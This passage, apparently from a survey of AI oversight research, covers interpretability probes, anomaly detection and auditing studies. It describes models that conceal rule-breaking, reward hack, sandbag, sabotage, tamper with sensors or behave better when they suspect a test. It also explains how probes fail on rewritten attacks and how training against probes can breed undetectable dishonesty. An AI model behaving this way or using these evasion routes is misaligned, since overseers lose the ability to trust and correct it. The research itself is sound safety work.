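A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually gave the honest answers higher scores than the lies. The right-hand column is optimistic because the researchers chose the best instructions after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance, using separate examples, it averaged 0.721.

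Probes trained and tested on replies from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations almost always contained a signal that separated lies from honest answers, but probes trained on other material often missed it. The signal may have been a topic or format that the lies in a dataset shared and the honest answers lacked, rather than deception itself. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it.

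*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes were similarly fragile when writing style changed. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data performed far worse on text in a different style. Training on varied styles restored their AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles they had not encountered. The paper also reports no single direction in the activations for deception. The best one gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and probes failed to transfer between subject areas.

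Training data also matters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes, including the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on models playing characters who contradict the facts. Developers present some of these probes as deception detectors but trained them on examples of lying in general. The difference matters in role-play, where a model can say false things without misleading anyone.

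The same thing could easily happen with the delivery-charge agent. Suppose developers label 500 reports from sessions in which the agent ran the tests and 500 from sessions in which it only claimed to, and the test database was offline in every session in the second group. A probe could score perfectly by detecting that the agent had met a database error. It would miss an agent that skipped the tests to save time.

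### Will the next step need a tool?

Tool use is easier to label than deception, because a record of the task shows whether the agent needed a tool at each step. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe estimated whether the next step required a tool, such as a search for a company's balance sheet. Another estimated whether the tool action was low, medium or high risk. Both used activations from the 32 tokens before the step, so they could warn an overseer before the agent acted.

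The researchers first split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, so that a person could check which features had raised a score. Probes on these features were easier to inspect than probes on the raw activations, but less accurate on the main test.

The tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% of the time for Gemma. For GPT-OSS, it identified 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and raised false alerts on 225 of the 966 that did not. The risk probe for GPT-OSS was right 90.3% of the time, but answering "low" every time would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 tool actions were low-risk. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

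When the researchers replayed tasks with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. The model's activations may have represented the need for a tool even though it didn't call one, or the probe may only have recognised the kinds of request that usually need one. The probe also flagged about three-quarters of all steps that needed a tool, and several of its most predictive features had labels such as "numerical values, sequences", which both fit the second explanation. Tatsat and Shater found that removing features from the probe's input changed its output, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show what caused the model's own decisions.

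They then tried the probes on another benchmark without retraining them. The tool-need probe matched the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, which they take as evidence that the signal transfers. But the error rates they report for the two models imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool, so a probe that always answered "yes" would have done about as well for GPT-OSS and better for Gemma.

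### Probes in commercial systems

Developers have used probes in products mostly to catch users who ask for harmful help. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag possible misuse in real time, as part of its response to cybersecurity risks. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to its safeguards with GPT-5.6. Probes suit this job because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service.

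*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the difficulties in detail. The team trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and the innocent questions that resemble them, such as how a past data breach happened.

Long prompts caused the worst failures. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. Suppose a 200-token prompt contains 100 tokens of an attack that score 5 each, and the other 100 score −1. The average is 2, well above a threshold of 0. If someone puts the same 100 tokens into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this problem, but in 900,000 harmless tokens a few are likely to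 score high by chance. The researchers got better results by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. This probe also has a small neural network in front of the weighted sums, so it is not strictly linear.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks missed after rewriting as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
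| Probe adding up 20 highest-token scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The ten-token probe was trained only on short prompts. Its error across all the tests, with false alarms on ordinary traffic penalized heavily, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

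Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms at this scale. On short prompts, the ten-token probe missed 8.6% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a million prompts would produce about 914 correct alarms and 6,993 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

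Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that monitors the whole exchange, including Claude's reply as it appears, and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't set it off. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and needs about 1% more computing power. In over 1,700 hours of trying to break it, people found one serious vulnerability but no method that worked across all the dangerous questions.

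Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. In the Gemini results, however, the ten-token probe missed twice as many attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash when another model had rewritten the attacks as stories. The two systems aren't directly comparable because the Gemini probes saw only the prompts and could not react to a harmful reply.

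Internal signals can also help people investigate an agent's misconduct. In rare cases, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules and tried to hide it. Anthropic found that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes, even where the model's text left its intentions unclear. Anthropic was examining episodes already known to involve misconduct, so the result doesn't show how often those features would cause false alarms in ordinary work.

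An overseer with a good probe can be much weaker than the agent, because the probe uses what the agent has already worked out. A probe with only a few thousand weights can flag an attack hidden in a program if the agent has recognised the attack and represents it clearly. But someone must first label the training examples correctly. Experts can do this for requests about hacking, but not for sabotage that no person would recognise. Planted examples of sabotage may not resemble what an agent does on its own initiative.

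### Three sensors that agree for the wrong reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't need examples of misbehaviour. Christiano and ARC have worked on it since 2022 as a way to protect the diamond in ARC's vault thought experiment without training a reporter to answer questions honestly. The overseer collects cases where it trusts the agent's results and obtains an explanation of why the agent's computation produces them. It raises an alarm when a new result has some other cause. The explanation can be a huge mathematical object that only a computer can use.

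*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the problem facing a defender who receives a trained network but knows nothing about its training. The defender also has a trusted set of inputs on which the network is known to behave normally. For each new input, the defender has to determine whether the output comes from the same mechanisms that operate on the trusted set.

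Suppose a camera, a scale and a motion detector monitor the diamond. An AI system carries out a plan only if it first predicts that all three will read "safe". The trusted set comes from a period when the system was too weak to tamper with anything. During that period the diamond stayed in place 90% of the time. When it was in place, each sensor read "safe" 99% of the time, and when it was missing, each still read "safe" 5% of the time, independently of the others.

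Each sensor therefore read "safe" in 89.6% of cases (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05). If the three readings were independent, they would all be "safe" 71.9% of the time (0.896³). They were all "safe" 87.3% of the time, and this extra agreement needs an explanation.

The system has learned to predict the agreement among the three readings, so something inside it must connect them. Suppose internal unit 4,112 is high when the diamond is in place and low when the diamond is missing, and all three predictions depend on this unit. An explanation that includes the unit accounts for the full 87.3%. The overseer can calculate this without knowing that the unit has anything to do with a diamond.

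Now the system considers two new plans. One locks the door against a thief, and the other installs software that makes every sensor read "safe" while the thief takes the diamond.

| | Locking the door | Tampering with the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted readings | Safe, safe, safe | Safe, safe, safe |
| Unit 4,112 | High | Low |
| Chance of these readings, according to the explanation | 97% | 0.0125% |
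| Alarm | No | Yes |

Under the explanation, three "safe" readings have only a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³) when unit 4,112 is low. The system predicts them anyway, so they must have another cause. An overseer that looked only at the predicted readings would approve both plans, as the human simulator would.

The overseer also doesn't have to anticipate the danger. For the policy that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an adversary had to describe the trigger before anyone could produce it. An anomaly detector could run when the factors arrived and flag that the output depended on a part of the network that had played no role in the trusted cases. It would have to flag this before the agent acted, since one bad action might be enough to cause the harm.

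### Arguments that fall short of proof

ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments for why a network will predict the sensors correctly. Like a proof, a heuristic argument is a formal object that a computer can work with, but it supports only an estimate, which a further argument can change. A mathematical proof would be far too long to find, if one exists at all, and an explanation in words is limited to what people can understand.

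ARC's presumption of independence treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think they are related. In the sensor example, this gives the starting estimate of 71.9%. The argument about unit 4,112 provides a reason to think the quantities are related and raises the estimate to 87.3%. The estimator G, from the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, would make and revise estimates this way in general.

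An explanation can also be too general or too specific. "Run the network and see what it predicts" accounts for every trusted reading, but it accounts equally well for the readings after tampering, so the alarm would never go off. If the explanation is a list of the exact internal states from the trusted cases, the alarm would go off at anything new. The overseer needs an explanation that covers the regular pattern in the trusted cases and little else, and it's hard to say exactly how general that explanation should be.

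### What could go wrong

The alarm detects unfamiliar causes, many of which are harmless. For example, the agent might protect the diamond by moving it to a stronger vault and fitting new sensors there, which would read "safe" for a new but good reason. A more capable agent will probably find more such improvements. Each time, the overseer must either reject the plan, which wastes some of the agent's ability, or investigate it, which may require the understanding that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

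A more serious possibility is that the usual cause of the agent's good behavior also leads it to deceive. An agent might behave well on the trusted cases because it works out what its overseer wants to see and provides it. If it later deceives the overseer by the same reasoning, its output has the usual cause and raises no alarm. Similarly, if a few of the trusted cases involved tampering that nobody noticed, the explanation of those cases may have to cover tampering too, and later tampering may not raise an alarm. The overseer therefore has to be right about the trusted cases, just as people training a reporter have to be right about the labels.

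Finding the explanation may also be impossible. A trained network, like an obfuscated program, could contain regularities that have no explanation much shorter than the network itself. The hardness result for exact linear estimators suggests that even a precisely defined version of the task can be intractable.

### Simpler detectors, tested so far

Researchers have tested anomaly detection with simpler statistical methods in place of heuristic arguments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. For each question, the experimenters collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a list x. They recorded the average μ and the pattern of variation Σ over easy questions with Alice, then scored each new question by its distance from that pattern:

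distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

This formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account which numbers usually rise and fall together. Suppose there are only two layers, whose outputs each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The distance is about 2.1 if both outputs are 2, but about 8.9 if one is 2 and the other is −2, although neither number is unusual by itself. The experimenters tested the detector on hard questions because in practice people may have trustworthy answers only to easy ones. This kind of detector records which combinations of numbers are normal, but not what produces them.

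In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on such models. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may be useful where mistakes do little harm, for example to pick out suspicious training data for a person to check or discard. For high-stakes uses, they expect that both the detectors and the ways of testing them will have to improve.

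*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* comes closer to comparing causes. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much a network's outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights. In the sensor example, slightly changing the weights behind unit 4,112 would alter the predictions for both the trusted cases and the locked door, but would have little effect on the predictions after tampering, which depend on other weights. An output that shares little of this dependence with any trusted case is suspicious. The method compares cases directly, so it doesn't provide the general explanation that ARC is looking for.

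If someone does find a way to produce such explanations, the overseers could be much less capable than the agent. They would need a set of cases they were right to trust and enough computing power to find the explanation. Larger agents would probably require more computing power. The overseers would not need to know what unit 4,112 represents. But without a more capable helper to investigate the alarms, they could safely allow the agent to succeed only in the ways it had succeeded on the trusted cases.

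## Does looking inside find what questioning the agent misses?

To inspect an agent's internal computation, an overseer needs access to its weights, special tools and often a lot of time. Asking questions needs none of these, so inspection is worth doing only if it finds things that questions miss. To test this, researchers plant a bad behaviour in a model, train the model not to admit to it, and hand the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often each method finds it.

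### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set such a challenge in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

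So people can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to show which of their methods helped. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise, because they now knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can replace the teams and begin each run without knowing the answer. It could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It tended to stick to an early guess, and it found the objective in only 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

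Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning the game. In one demonstration, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed the guess. This is decent evidence for inspection, but it comes largely from one model with one hidden objective. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the agent, which may have raised its score. Finally, the training data search worked on an objective that someone had deliberately trained in, and one that arose by accident might not leave such an obvious trace in the data.

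The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had a harder task because they also had to identify models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. One group at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd habits, such as using many double negatives, that might make them look suspicious.

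After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Questioning misled them because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their deliberate errors looked like real mistakes. Probes trained to detect deception did better, correctly identifying one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the double negatives also set off the probes, and the auditors had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones.

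The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore its full performance on that test. But innocent models sometimes improved too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. By inspecting the models, the auditors had found something that questioning missed, but it wasn't clear enough to act on.

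### Was it the inspection or the question?

An inspection tool may help an auditor for reasons unrelated to the model's internals. Suppose an auditor finds the hidden behaviour in 35 of 100 models by chatting with them, and in 45 with a tool that shows which internal features are active on 50 prepared prompts. The prompts also raise subjects the auditor hadn't thought of. If the auditor does just as well from the models' ordinary replies to those prompts alone, seeing the features didn't help.

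Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They also put a limit on how much an inspection tool can really add. Let D be the questions and answers an auditor already has, V any explanation the model gave, and W the tool's output. The auditor has to predict Y, the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the information in brackets together with X, then

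0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the amount of information, measured in nats, that W provides about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If it is zero, the best possible auditor gains nothing from the tool. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, a small fraction of the 0.69 nats in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. Real auditors are imperfect, so a tool can also help them notice something the answers already contained.

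To separate these effects, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each decision depended on one to four of ten facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its hidden rule might be to break it if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their real rule, another third to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest only to answer. One false explanation was that the user was unauthorised, the request was complex and the user had a low trust score. The false explanations never mentioned any fact that the real rule used.

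For each model, every auditor saw the same ten inputs with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to 90 more. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from the evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied it. Some auditors also got the model's explanations. To obtain these, the researchers started the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens. Other auditors got the output of one inspection tool for the same ten inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

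| Evidence besides the ten answers | Models that explain nothing | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
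| None, with a program that searches possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients estimate how much a small change to each fact would shift the model's answer towards yes or no, and relevance patching is a related method. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, to see which words the model would predict at that point. Circuit tracing maps how internal features affect one another, as in the Dallas example.

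Asking the models worked at least as well as any form of inspection when they explained themselves truthfully. When their explanations were false, asking was slightly worse than having no explanation, and relevance patching was better by 3.7 points. Relevance patching doesn't depend on what the model says, so its accuracy hardly changed between the three groups.

An overseer usually doesn't know which kind of model it has. If it could choose only one source, then by these averages it should ask for an explanation only if it thinks there is at least a 70% chance that the model is truthful. Below that, relevance patching gives more correct predictions on average. (An overseer can of course use both.)

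The gain from inspection is small, though, and the last row of the table makes it look smaller. A simple program with no access to the models' internals searched for decision trees that fit the ten answers. On the models that explained falsely, it did nearly as well as relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but its score shows that the language-model auditors could have learned more from the answers they had.

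Relevance patching looks more useful when auditors only need to identify which facts a model relied on, not the exact thresholds. Auditors received a combined score for how many of the relevant facts they named and how many of the facts they named were relevant. For models that explained nothing, they scored 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% without it. The advantage in predicting answers also grew to about ten points when auditors had three answers to work from instead of ten, except where the models explained truthfully.

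### Why most of the tools didn't help

Zhong and colleagues then asked what the tools were measuring. Each tool can score every fact, for example by how strongly the logit lens suggests the word "colour" when a model is deciding whether to buy a car. If a tool detects how the model decides, its scores should be high for facts in the hidden rule and low for the rest.

Whether a fact was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, and which fact it was accounted for only 3%. For the logit lens, the figures were about 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly showed that a model given a car's colour was processing the colour, which it would have shown whether or not the colour mattered to the decision. Activation oracles have a similar fault when they paraphrase the words around the activations they receive.

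Scores from sparse autoencoder features separated relevant from irrelevant facts no better than chance, even when the researchers used gradients to select the features. This suggests that the features themselves had lost the signal. The researchers also had an AI research agent look for a better method. It tried 78 variants over about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by one or two points, which is mostly within the margin of error.

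These models are tiny and follow simple artificial rules, and the auditors couldn't choose their questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in conditions this easy are unlikely to cope with a real audit. That seems reasonable for the tools as they stood, but features from a small model may be a poor guide to what better-trained features can do in a large one. An auditor also may not need to predict individual decisions. It would be valuable to know that a model checks whether anyone is logging its actions before it breaks a rule, even without knowing the exact threshold for risk.

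### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In a real audit, the auditor chooses what to ask and doesn't know what kind of problem to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues built many models for testing audits under these conditions. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, explains that with only a handful of models, nobody can tell whether a tool that works is generally good or just suits the way those models were made.

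The collection has 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 56. They trained two on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and two on 40,000 invented documents describing it.

At this stage, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the others to about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. Some models learned only from examples of good concealment, while others were also trained not to imitate examples of confession. The second method worked better and reduced confessions to about 1% or 2%.

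The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 setups, with 16 attempts on each model in each setup.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three arrangements raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them involved looking inside the target model. In each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for an unusual way of questioning the target: giving it raw text to continue with no conversation around it, having it write the user's next message, or writing the start of its answer for it.

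Inspection tools helped with some models and not others. The table shows the average change when the agent had one of the five inspection tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Trained on examples of concealment | Also trained against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| From conversations | Less than 1 point either way | 3.8 points worse |

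This is awkward for the argument in favour of inspection, because an overseer needs inspection most when a model won't talk, and these tools helped only with models that were relatively easy to catch by other means. With the models in the bottom right corner, which were the hardest to audit, nine of the twelve additional tools made the agent do worse than chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

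The comparison isn't quite fair to inspection, because the best questioning methods had another model's help in writing prompts and, unlike in *Pando*, the methods didn't all get the same number of questions. The elicitation confounder could also have favoured inspection, because three of the inspection tools came with 50 prepared prompts that the chat-only agent didn't have. The models had learned their secrets through narrow extra training, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour that developed more gradually might be harder to find.

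In some cases, a tool made a large difference. For example, one model cast doubt on proposals to regulate AI, but only when someone discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigating agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 when a second model helped it write prompts, so inspection found nothing here that better questions would have missed.

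Another model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. None of the inspection tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write messages as if it were the user, the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim to the model, saw the difference in tone, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version.

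### When a good clue doesn't lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs in which the agent had a tool for giving the model raw text to continue, it never used the tool. Other tools distracted it. One shifted the model's activations toward honesty and showed the agent the altered reply beside the normal one. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent spent its time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

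A third difficulty was working out what a clue meant. One of the 14 behaviours, which the delivery-charge agent may have had, is writing code that recognises the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. In a model with this behaviour, the sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. That feature is closely related to the answer, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing its solutions to fit the tests.

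The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is probably more capable than its target, Llama 3.3 70B, so the difficulty wasn't due to a weaker auditor. The agent needed the right idea, and a list of active features didn't supply it. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. They also had to filter the inspection tools' output heavily before an agent could use it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to do the same without knowing what to keep. The agent misread external evidence too. When it read summaries of conversations in which a model became steadily more excited, it mistook the excitement for flattery.

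### Evidence from the wrong case

An auditor can also reach the right conclusion but support it with unrelated internal evidence. Yoo (2026) tested for this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* by giving an auditor evidence from a different case.

Each of the 60 cases was a passage from a law or policy on AI. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to report what the passage required and cite evidence for each finding. Depending on the condition, it received notes on the passage, readings from inside another model (Gemma 2 2B) that had processed the passage, or both. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5, and higher scores are better in every column except the last.

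| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Readings from inside the model | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Readings from inside the model made the reports look better supported without improving their support. Citations per report rose from about 3.9 to 10.1, but the findings were less closely linked to the passage. The reports were most useful when the auditor had both the readings and the notes. But it then had about 23 pieces of evidence per case, compared with about three when it had only the notes, so the improvement over the notes may come partly from having more evidence.

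In another condition, Yoo gave the auditor readings from a different passage without telling it. The auditor still cited about 9.7 pieces of evidence per report, including 96% of the available labelled features, compared with 93% when the features came from the right passage. In 39 of the 60 reports, the findings were largely correct but the auditor severely misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence might be weak.

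The auditor could write a correct report because it could read the passage, and a small model's computation while reading a law reveals little about what the law requires. So the experiment tests whether an auditor notices when internal evidence is irrelevant, not whether inspection is useful. This auditor almost never noticed, though a more capable one might do better. An auditor of a real agent has no passage that contains the answer, so a reader would find it much harder to notice that a report's evidence didn't support its conclusions. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a report full of labelled features could easily produce it.

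Before relying on an auditor, a developer can easily test it with the same design, by giving it some readings from the wrong model or session and seeing whether its conclusions or confidence change.

### What inspection has added before a release

Anthropic audits its models before release and has cited these audits as evidence that the models are unlikely to sabotage its work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that looked only at behaviour. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training.

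An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each of the five models. A human auditor had two hours to judge all five from the results, and he got every one right. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had nearly always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this information when it condensed thousands of notes into one report.

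The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so questioning was enough. Questioning might fail with a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends, since more questions would only produce more good behaviour. Anthropic has used internals most for this problem. Yalvaçer describes the method in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Researchers look for activations indicating that the model suspects a test, even if it doesn't say so, then suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. If it behaves worse, the ordinary tests had made it look better than it was.

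Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes a section on this kind of experiment and an estimate of how often the model suspected a test without saying so. In the April results for Opus 4.7, suppressing the model's representation of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning but released the model.

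Reading more transcripts of Opus 4.7 could not have produced that result, because the model recognised, or may have recognised, that it was being tested in all the ordinary tests. The result is probably the best example in a commercial model of inspection finding what questioning misses, but it needs some caution. Suppressing the idea of a test could have other effects too. In *AuditBench*, adjusting a model's activations towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have. To rule this out, researchers would have to make equally large changes to unrelated activations and check that deception didn't rise by as much.

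Inspecting models' internals has also helped to interpret misconduct that ordinary tests had already found. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them, as with the earlier cases of concealment in Mythos Preview. This matters to developers because a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands it.

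The same card reports that Mythos 5 often suspects it is being tested and doesn't always mention it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned such suspicions significantly more often than its predecessors did. An overseer who reads only the text would learn more about Sonnet 5's suspicions than about Mythos 5's, and might wrongly conclude that Sonnet 5 was more suspicious.

In most of this work, researchers look for things they have already thought of. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic monitored features for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress. A problem that matched none of them could pass unnoticed, just as a probe misses kinds of deception that were not in its training data. It is also unclear how much the tools help. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for Mythos Preview, the researchers used gradients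 to find which sparse autoencoder features influenced the model's behaviour. A similar method gave no benefit in *Pando*, although Anthropic trained its autoencoder on the model it was studying, and that model is vastly larger than Gemma 2 2B.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated how often Opus 4.8 recognised a test. It also notes that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Shared assumptions would also be a concern for inspection if a developer used one Claude model to label another's features and a third to judge its transcripts, because all three could overlook the same thing.

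## Should an agent be trained on what its overseer sees inside it?

An audit examines a finished model, but in informed oversight, what the overseer learns from the agent's internals has to affect the reward during training. If a probe indicated that the delivery-charge agent's claim about passing tests was false, the developers would lower the reward for that report. After enough of these penalties, the agent should stop making false claims. But it might instead learn to limit its false claims to those the probe misses. The agent would then still be dishonest, and the probe would no longer detect it.

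### What a penalty selects for

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts favours thoughts that are more aligned, but also misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

This doesn't require the agent to know about the probe or want to fool it, because training rewards a false claim more when the probe misses it. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible results for the delivery-charge agent.

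| | Honest reports | False reports the probe detects | False reports the probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| After the penalty, if false reports have no other advantage | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| After ten rounds, if missed false reports grow 1.5 times as fast as honest ones | 21% | 0% | 79% |

In the middle row, the penalty has cut false reports from 40% to 6%. In the bottom row, users prefer good news, so false reports that escape the penalty receive more reward than honest ones and gradually replace them. The probe raises no alarms in either case, so the developers can't use it to tell which result they have.

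The outcome therefore depends on whether training can find dishonest behavior that the overseer misses, and on how much that behavior would increase the agent's reward. A universal overseer would detect all dishonesty, so rewarding the agent based on the overseer's judgments would be safe in this respect. Yudkowsky's argument applies when the overseer's reading of the network is incomplete, as all current readings of large networks are.

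Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the argument as it applies to language models. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on such readings "the Most Forbidden Technique" because developers need them to find out when a model is misbehaving. Byrnes would make an exception if interpretability became so good that a model could not hide a bad thought, but he considers this unlikely.

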